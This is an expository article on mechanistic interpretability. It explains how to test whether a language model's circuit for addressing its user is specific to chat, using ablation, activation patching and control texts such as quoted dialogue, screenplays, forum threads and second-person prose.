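# Control texts for testing whether a language model circuit is specific to dialogue

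## User-addressing circuits and how they are studied

A user-addressing circuit is the set of parts of a language model, and the connections between them, that causes the model to treat someone as the person it is talking to. When a chatbot answers a complaint with "you could try restarting it", some computation inside the model has linked "you" to the person who complained and made a reply more likely than a continuation of the complaint. Researchers study these circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning research that explains what a neural network does by describing its internal computations.

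Researchers do not yet know whether these circuits exist only for conversation with a user. Language models learn from novels, scripts and forum threads before they learn to act as assistants, and people in those texts often address one another. A model may therefore answer its user with circuits it first learned for dialogue between characters. To test this, researchers compare chats with control texts, which share some properties of a chat but lack the one under test. "Specific to dialogue" can mean several things, and the right control depends on which is meant.

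### How a chat reaches the model

A chat window displays separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running models, explains that every language model only continues a token sequence, even if it has been trained for chat. The library stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with its text and a role (user, assistant, or "system" for standing instructions). A chat template then turns the list into one string, with special tokens marking the turns.

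Templates differ even between closely related models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which both descend from Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts an instruction marker before and after each user message and leaves the assistant's text unlabelled, while Zephyr's puts a role marker before every turn. According to Hugging Face, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes an experiment that changes only the role around a fixed piece of text. It records the exact markers for each model, arguing that an effect which survives such different markers cannot be an artefact of one template.

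Many chat templates end the prompt with a few tokens that mark the start of an assistant turn. Without these tokens, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A user-addressing circuit probably takes part of its input from them.

### From base model to chat model

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can only continue documents, but *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that it can already serve as a crude assistant. If the document is a transcript in which a human asks questions and an assistant answers them, the most probable continuation of the assistant's turn is an answer. A 2021 prompt cited there uses this by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. In post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant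 and adjust its parameters until the assistant's turns come closer to what they want. The result is a chat model.

If a base model was never trained on the chat format, any response to that format must come from later training. This is nearly the case for some models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes models in which the embeddings of the chat markers (the vectors that represent them inside the model) keep their random starting values throughout pretraining and first change in a middle stage of training. In the larger Laguna model, the mismatch between these random vectors and those of ordinary tokens made training unstable. Its developers therefore set each marker's starting vector to the average of the vectors for the word pieces that spell it, so that the marker drew on ordinary text from the beginning.

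PLaMo 2 is a counterexample. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) states that the model's pretraining data already included question-and-answer material and the special token that later separates chat turns, and that pretraining gave the model some ability to chat. Comparing base and chat models therefore has to start with checking how the particular model was trained.

### Components, features and circuits

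Chat models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which runs through all the layers and which researchers call the residual stream. The two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP blocks, take their input from this stream and add their output back to it. As Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, spell out, the input to any component is therefore a sum of earlier outputs:

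$$x_v = \sum_{u \to v} o_u$$

Here $x_v$ is the input to component $v$, and $o_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$, with the token's own embedding as the first term.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. An MLP block, the feed-forward part of a layer, transforms the information at a single position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example, much simpler than real cases, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" into the residual stream at "Peace", which until then holds only the embedding of "Peace". One neuron in the next layer's MLP block responds to the combination and adds a signal to the stream that raises the score of "Prize".

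Heads and MLP blocks are also large. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, point out that components of this size play many unrelated roles across different texts. Single neurons are little better, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and seems to smear each concept over many of them, an arrangement known as superposition. Many researchers therefore work with features, directions in the activations that tend to stand for one concept each. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second, shallow network, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defines with two formulas:

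$$z = \sigma(xW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from it. Training rewards both an accurate copy and a $z$ with few active entries. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the list of features may be incomplete.

Ameisen and colleagues give a worked example using a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder. They gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and it completed the acronym with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each fed features that promote the word's first letter in the right place. These in turn fed a feature that promotes "DAG" as a whole. Other features detected that the text was inside an acronym.

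A chain of this sort is a circuit, a small subgraph of the model that causes a particular behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge means that one component reads what another has added to the residual stream. Hanna and colleagues estimate that circuits generally cover no more than 5% of a model. It can be misleading to speak of "the" circuit for a behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one simple copying task from five models and found that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation. Their task did not involve users, but a user-addressing circuit may also be one of several adequate subgraphs.

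### What ablation and patching replace

To test whether a component causes a behaviour, researchers change its activation while the model runs and see how this affects the output. In ablation, they replace the activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero is the simplest choice, but activations are seldom zero in normal operation. Hanna and colleagues warn that a drop in performance after zero ablation may therefore come from the network's abnormal state rather than the loss of the component. Using the component's mean activation over a dataset disrupts the network less, although the mean can also lie outside the normal range.

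Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a run on another real input. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt twice, first normally and then with one component's activation overwritten by the saved value. If the score of "Paris" is higher and that of "Rome" is lower than in the normal run, the component carries information about the landmark.

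The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. When Heimersheim and Nanda replace the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, patching locates the parts of the model that represent the language. If the two prompts instead ask for the city and the country of the Colosseum, patching locates the parts that select which fact to recall. Patching misses whatever the two prompts have in common. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss a component that only represents that the answer is a country. By the same reasoning, patching between two chats will miss components that every chat activates.

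In patching experiments, the "clean" input produces the behaviour, and the "corrupted" input is a variant that does not. Researchers can copy activations in either direction.

| Operation | Run that the researcher alters | Replacement value | What a successful result indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Clean | Zero | The behaviour breaks without the component's contribution |
| Mean ablation | Clean | The component's average over a dataset | The same, with less disturbance to the network |
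| Noising | Clean | The component's value on the corrupted input | The clean value was necessary to keep the behaviour |
| Denoising | Corrupted | The component's value on the clean input | The clean value was sufficient to restore the behaviour |

### Necessity and sufficiency

A part of the model is necessary for a behaviour if removing it harms the behaviour, and sufficient if the part alone reproduces it. Neither property implies the other. Suppose one head responds to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, another responds to a question at the end of the previous turn, and either is enough to trigger a reply to the user. Noising one head changes nothing because the other still triggers the reply, so a researcher who noised the heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Denoising them one at a time would reveal both. If a reply required both heads, noising either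 one would show that it matters, but denoising either one alone would not.

Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models. In one task, a model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and has to supply "Mary". When researchers ablate the heads that copy the name to the output, previously inactive backup heads copy it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. An ablation would then show only about 30% of what the original component contributes.

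Sufficiency also has a weaker and a stronger form. In the "Nobel Peace" example, denoising the single neuron restores "Prize", but only because the copied value already reflects the head and the embeddings before it. Under the stricter standard of Hanna and colleagues, a circuit must still perform the task when everything outside it is ablated, and the task must fail when the circuit itself is ablated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, similarly requires that patching restore the behaviour, ablation destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit preserve it, and the effect carry over to examples not used in the search.

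These results hold only for the kind of input the researcher tried. If ablating a component stops a model from addressing its user, that shows the component is necessary for this behavior in chats, but it doesn't show what the component does on text from a novel.

### Conversation in the pretraining text

That gap matters because conversation is ordinary pretraining material. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, including comment sections and discussion forums, question-and-answer forums, transcripts (interviews, court hearings, films), and creative writing such as novel chapters. Some developers deliberately add more conversation. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, lists StackExchange, HackerNews and Ubuntu IRC (live chat logs) among its sources. The model's developers also rebuilt HackerNews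 discussions into threads. Training data like this contains many exchanges between people, often with a name or a line break marking each turn.

There is some evidence that chat models reuse what they learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model typically still work on the chat model made from it, which suggests that many features keep their meaning. *The Persona Selection Model* gives the example of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates both when the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and on stories about characters who face one. However, these features concern traits and situations, and we can learn little from a feature for inner conflict about how a model picks out its addressee. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that reused features may be overrepresented in what researchers find if they are easier to interpret than features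 created by post-training.

A component that is highly active in chats may serve the same function in other text, so its activity in chats alone cannot show that it is specific to dialogue. Looking at only one kind of text can be badly misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, by looking at the sentences that activated it most. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs, so the neuron looked like a detector of song titles. But the same neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported an event, and those from online novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

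Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators, who did not know which sets of sentences were random, both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the neurons they examined, compared with 14% of the random sets. But each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text. Random directions in the model's activation space produced patterns just as often as real neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the neuron encodes anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the texts themselves. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences furthest in any direction share whatever is common in that region. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) identifies another cause, which is looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most.

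The study used BERT, which is not a chat model, and included no chats. But chats are, if anything, a narrower slice of language than Quora questions, since they all have the same markers and the same two roles. If a researcher ranks only chats by a head's activity, the top results will contain users and assistants whatever the head does. The ranking starts to be informative once it includes quoted speech, scripts and other texts in which people address each other. Even strong activity in both chats and novels doesn't show that a component does the same job in both, because a large component can do different jobs in different texts. Testing this requires an intervention in each kind of text.

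## What "specific to dialogue" can mean

A circuit that is specific to dialogue might work only when the model itself is one of the speakers, or it might work whenever a text shows people talking to each other. The example below illustrates the difference and does not come from a published experiment.

### The flat-tyre example

A user writes "I got a flat tyre", and the assistant's reply begins "Sorry about". If the next word is a possessive, it should be "your", because the model is addressing the person with the flat tyre. If the user writes "He got a flat tyre" instead, the word should be "his". The two prompts form a minimal pair because they differ in one word and call for different continuations.

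Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. The measure for the example is the difference between two of these scores:

$$D = \text{logit}(\text{" your"}) - \text{logit}(\text{" his"})$$

The space before each word is part of the token. A model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its logits, so $D$ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "your" to that of "his". If $D$ is 2, "your" is about seven times as probable as "his". The model may well give "that" a higher probability than either, but this doesn't affect $D$.

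A working model should give a positive $D$ after "I" and a negative one after "He". Researchers need both values because an ablation might lower $D$ by the same amount in both cases, by making "your" less likely everywhere, while the model still distinguishes the user from the third person. If the ablation destroys that distinction, the two values of $D$ converge.

The same pair fits into other frames:

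| Frame | Text up to the point of measurement |
|---|---|
| Chat | The user's turn contains "I/He got a flat tyre." The assistant's turn opens with "Sorry about" |
| Quoted exchange | "I/He got a flat tyre," said Ben. Ana replied, "Sorry about |
| Screenplay | The line under the name BEN is "I/He got a flat tyre." The line under ANA opens with "Sorry about" |
| Forum thread | A post by ben_84 contains "I/He got a flat tyre." The reply by ana_k opens with "Sorry about" |
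| Second-person prose | You/He got a flat tyre. Ana is sorry about |

In the second-person prose, nobody replies to anyone. The text also already uses "you", so the model does not have to turn one speaker's "I" into another speaker's "your".

### Five hypotheses

On the narrowest reading, the circuit serves only chats in which the model itself takes part. Ablating it would stop the model from saying "your" to its user, but Ana would still say "your" to Ben in a novel. Some evidence suggests that chat models separate their own voice from those of characters. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compared Gemma-3-4B-IT answering as its default assistant, playing an assigned persona and writing stories. Filtering left 108, 225 and 196 sparse autoencoder features from an early, a middle and a late layer, of which only 1, 7 and 4 were present in both the assistant and the story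 settings. But the story requests did not address anyone as "you", so the comparison left out the features that were most active on that word. The result also concerns who is speaking, and a model could represent its speakers separately while using one circuit to identify the addressee for all of them.

A second hypothesis is that the circuit serves any depicted exchange between speakers, and the user is just the person who spoke last. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers collected dialogues in which a human and an assistant each had a given emotion, and extracted a vector for each emotion from the model's activations. The vector for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn closely matched the vector for the human's emotion during the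 human's turn. The model seemed to represent the emotions of "the present speaker" and "the other speaker", whoever they were. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with ordinary names produced very similar vectors.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) report a similar result for Qwen3-32B in *Slot Machines*. They had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters, and trained classifiers to recover the characters' traits from the model's activations. The model stored the traits of the current character and the previous one in separate directions, and neither direction was specific to the user or the assistant. The results were the same when the user and the assistant described themselves. Both studies favour the second hypothesis over the first, but they show how a model represents speakers and characters, and neither identifies the circuit that chooses "your".

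The circuit could also be broader and operate on any text that addresses a "you", including recipes, letters and instruction manuals. It would then connect second-person words to an addressee whether or not anyone answers. Comparing chats with novels cannot distinguish this hypothesis from the previous one, because Ana's reply to Ben is both part of an exchange and addressed to a "you".

The circuit might instead serve all text. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, such as addition and science questions, from five models. They measured the specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the mean loss when other tasks' circuits are ablated. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to find them. For circuits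 made of individual neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points. None of the tasks involved addressing a user, but a user-addressing circuit made of whole heads and MLP blocks could easily be just as general. Li and Subramani also point out that two tasks may share components because the model solves both the same way or because every task needs those components. So if a chat circuit overlaps with a circuit for novels, researchers still have to check text without any dialogue.

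The last hypothesis is that a small chat-only part responds to a chat and turns on machinery that other texts also use. The markers that open the assistant's turn are an obvious trigger. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models. Of the features that the crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone, 40% fired mainly on chat template tokens. They also fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, but kept the chat model's own activations at the template tokens. This closed roughly half of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first few tokens of a reply.

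Some evidence also suggests that a switch can be arbitrary. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that cues of a few tokens can make base models reason step by step. Even an arbitrary token can become such a cue if it replaces an existing cue in the training data. A chat marker could trigger a reply to the user in the same way, although the experiments concerned reasoning.

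### What ablation should do in each frame

The hypotheses make different predictions about the flat-tyre example. In the table, "fails" means that ablating the circuit brings the two values of $D$ together, and "intact" means that they stay apart. The last column uses only the text "He got a flat tyre. Ana is sorry about", in a passage that addresses nobody. In that column, "fails" means that "his" is no longer more probable than "your".

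| What the circuit serves | Chat | Quoted exchange | Screenplay | Forum thread | Second-person prose | Prose without a "you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own chats | Fails | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Any depicted exchange | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Intact | Intact |
| Any text that addresses a "you" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Intact |
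| All text | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Switch plus shared machinery, ablating only the switch | Fails | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Switch plus shared machinery, ablating the machinery | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Depends on what the machinery serves | Depends on what the machinery serves |

Ablating only the switch should have the same effects as ablating a circuit that serves only the model's own chats. A researcher who has found the switch but not the components it turns on would therefore wrongly conclude that the model has a whole circuit reserved for chats with its user. Distinguishing the two cases requires ablating those components separately.

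Real results may not fit any row. Ablating a circuit that depends on a label before each turn could hurt performance on chats, screenplays and forum threads but not on quoted speech, where the speaker's name often comes after the words. The damage can also be partial. When Li and Subramani ablated the components in the addition circuit but not in the comparison circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A similar result for chats and novels would support the claim that the circuit matters more in chats, but not that it matters only there.

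### Activation, causation and origin

The table is about causal specificity, which means that removing a circuit harms the model's performance only in chats. People often confuse this with two other claims, that the circuit is active only in chats (selective activation) and that chat training created it (origin). Any one of the three can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose a head fires at the start of every assistant turn and nowhere else, but no later component uses its output to choose between "your" and "his". The head is selectively active, yet ablating it leaves $D$ unchanged. It might also predate chat training if the pretraining data contained chat markers, as PLaMo 2's did. If a head's output on a novel is already zero, replacing it with zero cannot change how the model handles the novel, but this doesn't show that ablating the head would change how the model handles chats.

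Experiments on other tasks suggest that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its effect in practice. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for units that help models reason about other people's beliefs. They compared activations on ten stories about a mistaken belief with activations on ten stories about an outdated photograph, then set the most responsive 1% of units to zero. Across 11 language models, this did not hurt performance on belief questions significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones. Removing units selected for difficult arithmetic hurt performance on the belief questions more than removing the "belief" units did. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that using broader sets of stories might identify better units. A contrast between a few chats and a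 few novels would have the same weakness.

Earlier work on neural networks gave mixed results. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study in which ablating units that responded to one class of input reduced the network's accuracy on specific classes, but not always on the class the ablated unit responded to. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites other researchers who found that units selective for linguistic features mattered more than less selective ones. Selective activity is therefore at best a way to choose candidates for ablation.

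A feature's activity can even suggest the wrong kind of text. Danilov and colleagues found a feature that was active in every story request and essentially absent from ordinary assistant replies. Its activity suggests a story feature, but strengthening it made the assistant appear as a commentator and describe how a story should be written. Reading information from activations carries a similar risk. In Bogdan and Lindsey's experiments, the previous character's traits could be recovered from the model's activations, but the model did not use that copy of the information to answer questions such as whether anyone in the story was tall.

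Causal specificity can also hold without selective activation. A head might record who spoke last in every kind of text. In the novel, the words "said Ben" and "Ana replied" might give the model a second way to work out whom Ana is addressing, so it would still succeed after the head was ablated. A chat without names might offer no second way, and the model would fail. The head would be active everywhere but necessary only in chats, and it could easily have formed during pretraining. Its ablation results would match the first row of the table even though it also recorded who spoke last in the novel.

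Conversely, chat training might create a new head that links "your" to an addressee. If the head responds to any change of speaker, it will also be active in screenplays, and the model may come to depend on it there. The claim about origin would then be true and the other two false.

It is hard to tell whether a behaviour originates in chat training, because it may already have been available in the base model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters in two chat models and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. The base models then more often described themselves as therapists or consultants when completing openings such as "My job is to". Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant is mainly based on helpful human characters in the pretraining text and later gains other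 associations, such as being an AI. Like the reused features that Marks and colleagues describe, this finding concerns the assistant's character, not how the model identifies its user.

Whether training adds new mechanisms to a model may also depend on the kind of training. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids in which a base model wrote the text and signals from a reasoning model determined when it took steps such as checking a result. For reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on mathematics problems. For models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, they recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms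 it already has, while imitation installs new ones, but the low score could also mean that their method failed to find existing mechanisms. Chat training usually includes imitation of example dialogues, so it may do more than teach a model when to use existing mechanisms.

Comparing the two models' features does not settle this either. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" when it appears in the chat model but not in the base model, which is different from being active only in chats. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features this way, but most of them failed a stricter test of whether the base model lacked them. A different training method largely fixed this, but Minder and colleagues still could not tell whether a feature was new or an old one that had started to fire on different text. A more direct test of origin would be to give the base model the flat-tyre pair as a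 screenplay. If the same heads already carry the information that leads to "your", chat training did not create them.

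## Quoted speech, screenplays, forum threads and second-person prose as controls

A screenplay differs from a chat in several ways. If ablating a circuit harms a model's chats but not its screenplays, the reason could be that screenplays lack chat markers, that they have scene descriptions between speeches, or that nobody expects the model to answer. One kind of control text cannot separate these explanations, so researchers need several kinds, each sharing a different set of properties with chats.

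| Text | Alternating turns | Speaker labels | First and second person | Addressee | Narrator | Model expected to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Yes | Role markers | Both | The model, then the user | No | Yes |
| Chat transcript pasted into a document | Yes | Role names in ordinary text | Both | The other participant in the transcript | No | No |
| Forum thread | Yes, often among many people | Usernames | Both | An earlier poster, or anyone who reads the thread | No | No |
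| Screenplay | Yes | Character names | Both | Another character in the scene | Scene descriptions | No |
| Quoted dialogue in a novel | Yes, with interruptions | Irregular, often after the words | Both | Another character in the scene | Yes | No |
| Instructions | No | No | Mostly second | Whoever follows them | No | No |
| Second-person fiction | No | No | Mostly second | A "you" who is also a character | Yes | No |
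| Monologue without an addressee | No | No | Mostly first | Nobody | Often the speaker | No |

A researcher can measure a model's preference for "your" over "his" in every row. The last column records whether someone has written to the model and will read its continuation as a reply.

### Speakers, addressees and bystanders

In the early 1980s the sociologist Erving Goffman and the psychologists Herbert Clark and Thomas Carlson argued for finer distinctions than "speaker" and "hearer". In *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2025) distinguish the resulting roles by whether the speaker is addressing the person, whether the person is a ratified (accepted) member of the conversation, and whether the speaker knows the person is listening. All three are true of an addressee. A side-participant is a ratified member, and the speaker knows they are listening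 but is addressing someone else. A bystander is neither addressed nor a ratified member, and the speaker may not know they are there.

One of their examples comes from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. Leonard and Sheldon are seeing off Penny and Amy. Leonard tells Penny to have fun, and she thanks him, then turns to Amy and asks, "Are you ready?" Here "you" means Amy, although Leonard was the last person to speak to Penny. A scene with three or more people can therefore show whether a circuit follows the other speaker or the addressee, who are always the same person in a chat with one user.

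However, the written words often don't reveal the addressee. Penny selects Amy by looking at her and turning towards her, which a transcript leaves out. Chang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to name the addressees in clips from four television series. It scored 36 out of 100 from the text alone, 43 with still images and 68 with video and sound. Human annotators who watched the clips agreed with one another at about 93. The model also had to work out who was speaking, which a labelled script would show, but researchers should still choose passages whose words make clear who "you" is.

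The characters in this scene don't speak to the screenplay's reader, count the reader as part of their group or know that the reader exists. The closest role is bystander, but even a bystander could normally be in the room. A model that continues the script may write Amy's answer, but Penny did not ask the model anything. In a chat, the model is the addressee of the user's message and then the speaker of the reply. Screenplays and novels therefore test whether a circuit needs the model itself to be addressee and speaker, or only needs the text to contain someone in those roles.

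### Quoted speech in fiction

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Mrs Bennet tells her husband, "you will wait on him of course", and he replies, "You forced me into visiting him last year". The word "you" refers first to him and then to her. A model must make the same switch when it turns a user's "I" into "you" in its reply. Quoted dialogue shares this switch with chat, but it has no chat markers or fixed position for the speaker's name, and narration surrounds the speeches. Comparing novels with screenplays, which label each speech, can therefore show whether a circuit depends on turn labels.

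*Improving Quotation Attribution with Fictional Character Embeddings* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of quotes in novels. In explicit quotes the narrator names the speaker ("said Mrs. Bennet"), in anaphoric quotes the narrator uses a pronoun or common noun ("said he"), and implicit quotes have no attribution. BookNLP, a widely used program for analysing novels, is often almost perfect on explicit quotes, but in an early test on 22 novels it identified the right speaker for only about 63% of all quotes.

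The position of the speaker's name also matters. A language model processes text from left to right, so a name after the closing quotation mark cannot help it predict the words inside the quotation. "Ana replied," before the speech works roughly like Zephyr's role markers, while an implicit quote is more like Mistral's unlabelled assistant turn. A control set that mixes these two kinds of quote could hide an effect that occurs in only one of them.

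Researchers often collect dialogue from novels by extracting everything between quotation marks. *NightmareDiscourseBench* (Carroll, Kirilloff and Leigh, 2026) distinguishes quotation marks, which are only typography, from direct speech and dialogue. Direct speech is a character's spoken words reported verbatim, with or without quotation marks. Dialogue is direct speech addressed to someone else or said in response to them, so a character who mutters to himself produces direct speech but not dialogue.

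Quotation marks and speech can each occur without the other. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) has no quotation marks, and a character's question appears as "Said he, Why don't you wear your usual clothes?" The narrator of Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence* puts quotation marks around "the thing" for irony when nobody is speaking. Quotation marks can also enclose thoughts and letters. Carroll and colleagues marked 621 passages in excerpts from 12 novels, chosen to be difficult, and found 556 passages of speech, 34 embedded texts such as letters, 15 thoughts, and 16 other cases, including ironic quotation marks.

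Such mistakes can bias a test of specificity in either direction. Suppose a circuit serves all dialogue, but the researcher's sample of dialogue from novels includes thoughts and ironic phrases. Ablating the circuit won't harm the model's predictions on those passages, so the average damage on novels will be too low and the circuit will look more specific to chats than it is. If the researcher deletes everything in quotation marks to obtain prose without dialogue, Richardson's conversations will remain, and the circuit will seem to matter in ordinary narration.

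Better software reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Carroll and colleagues tested BookNLP's detection of direct speech with the F1 score, which is 1 when a program finds every passage and makes no false detections. BookNLP averaged 0.88 and 0.85 on two existing collections, 0.77 on their difficult excerpts and 0.74 on six complete novels. It scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on three of those novels.

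### Screenplays and plays

In a screenplay, the character's name comes before each speech, much as a role marker comes before each turn in a chat. Screenplays are therefore a good test of whether a circuit is used for depicted conversations in general, because missing labels are a less likely explanation if no effect is found. They also contain a kind of narration. *CML-Bench* (2025) lists scene headings with the place and time, descriptions of what the audience sees and hears, dialogue, and parentheticals, which are short notes on how to say a line. *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (2026) reports an average of 180 lines of dialogue and 133 descriptions of actions per lead character in a sample of 160 American films.

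The writer addresses a screenplay's descriptions and parentheticals to the people making the film, so researchers should measure a circuit's effect inside the speeches. A parenthetical such as "(to Ben)" can help by naming the addressee, but it also provides a cue that chats lack.

Screenwriters use spacing to separate speeches from descriptions, and software can lose that spacing when it extracts the text. *MovieSum* (2024) describes a collection of 2,200 English screenplays whose developers restored the layout by hand because extraction had destroyed most of it. *MBTI Personality Prediction for Fictional Characters Using Movie Scripts* (2022) reports that indent sizes also vary between scripts. Its developers had successfully labelled only 29% of their scripts when they formed an initial "silver" set. If speeches run into descriptions, the model may fail to identify the speaker even before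 the ablation, so the ablation can reduce its performance only slightly.

Film dialogue also differs from real conversation. It preserves turn-taking and habits such as returning a greeting, but it is more compact, with a steadier rhythm and less repetition, according to *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Serban, Lowe and colleagues, 2015). It may also depend on events that aren't described in the dialogue.

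Many film conversations are very short. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (2011) introduced the Cornell movie dialogs, which contain 220,579 exchanges from 617 films. Serban and colleagues point out that there are only about 300,000 utterances, so many excerpts contain just one. *Statistical laws and linguistics differ in naturalistic video and fictional conversations* (2025) describes a selection from these films that excluded empty entries, non-fiction and conversations with fewer than ten utterances. The remaining 3,104 conversations average about 14 utterances each.

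Another collection keeps only passages where one character speaks, another responds and the first speaks again, which cut it from over a million pairs of lines to 86,000. The filter removes most scenes with more than two speakers and makes the rest more like chats. It also removes scenes like Penny's, which could be used to distinguish the addressee from the previous speaker.

Film subtitles usually have no speaker labels, so a script and the subtitles of the same film give researchers similar dialogue with and without names. Stage plays are reliably labelled and often old enough to be freely available. Michel and colleagues gathered 499 English plays from the 15th to the 20th century. In the early ones, a speaker may address one person as "thou", so a researcher who measures only the model's score for "your" would miss a correct "thy".

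### Forum threads

A forum thread consists of messages real people typed to one another. It has no narrator, and a username marks each post. Many threads, like many chats, open with a request for help, and the subjects are similar. If a circuit matters when a user asks a chatbot about a flat tyre but not when a forum member answers the same question, the topic cannot explain the difference.

Forum threads are less useful for testing whether the model itself has to be addressed. Someone who writes "Has anyone else had this problem?" is addressing everyone who reads the post, and any reader could answer. Unlike the reader of a screenplay, a forum reader is therefore at least a side-participant and sometimes an addressee. A reply to a named poster about "your tyre" is a cleaner control than an answer to an open question.

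A thread can also have any number of participants, and a reply may appear far below the post it answers. Serban and colleagues describe a collection of 1.7 billion Reddit comments that includes each comment's author and position in the reply tree, so researchers can reconstruct who was answering whom. This is harder with the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, which contains about 930,000 technical support conversations from a chat channel where many people wrote at once. Its developers used a set of rules to separate the conversations, and the most common error was a missing message. If a reply says "you" and the message it answers is missing, the model cannot identify the addressee from the text.

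### Three kinds of "you"

Second-person prose tests whether a circuit serves any text with a "you", or only text in which people answer each other. The word can mean different things, however, as these invented examples show:

- "You can't find a taxi when it rains" is about people in general. The writer could replace "you" with "one", and nobody in particular is the addressee.
- "Before you loosen the nuts, apply the handbrake" addresses whoever is changing the tyre. The writer does not know who that will be and does not expect an answer.
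- "You get out of the car and see that the tyre is flat" might open a story. Here "you" is a character, and readers don't take the sentence as a claim about their own cars.

A circuit that links "you" to a particular person could be necessary for the story but irrelevant to the sentence about taxis. If a researcher puts both in one control set, the average might suggest that the circuit has a weak effect on second-person prose, when it has a strong effect on one kind and none on the other.

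The same ambiguity occurs in chats. An assistant that writes "you should check the pressure once a month" may be advising this user or stating a general rule, so researchers need to classify each "you" in the chats as well. Instructions have a further disadvantage as controls because assistants often give them. A circuit shared by chats and manuals might help the model explain a procedure rather than identify who is being addressed.

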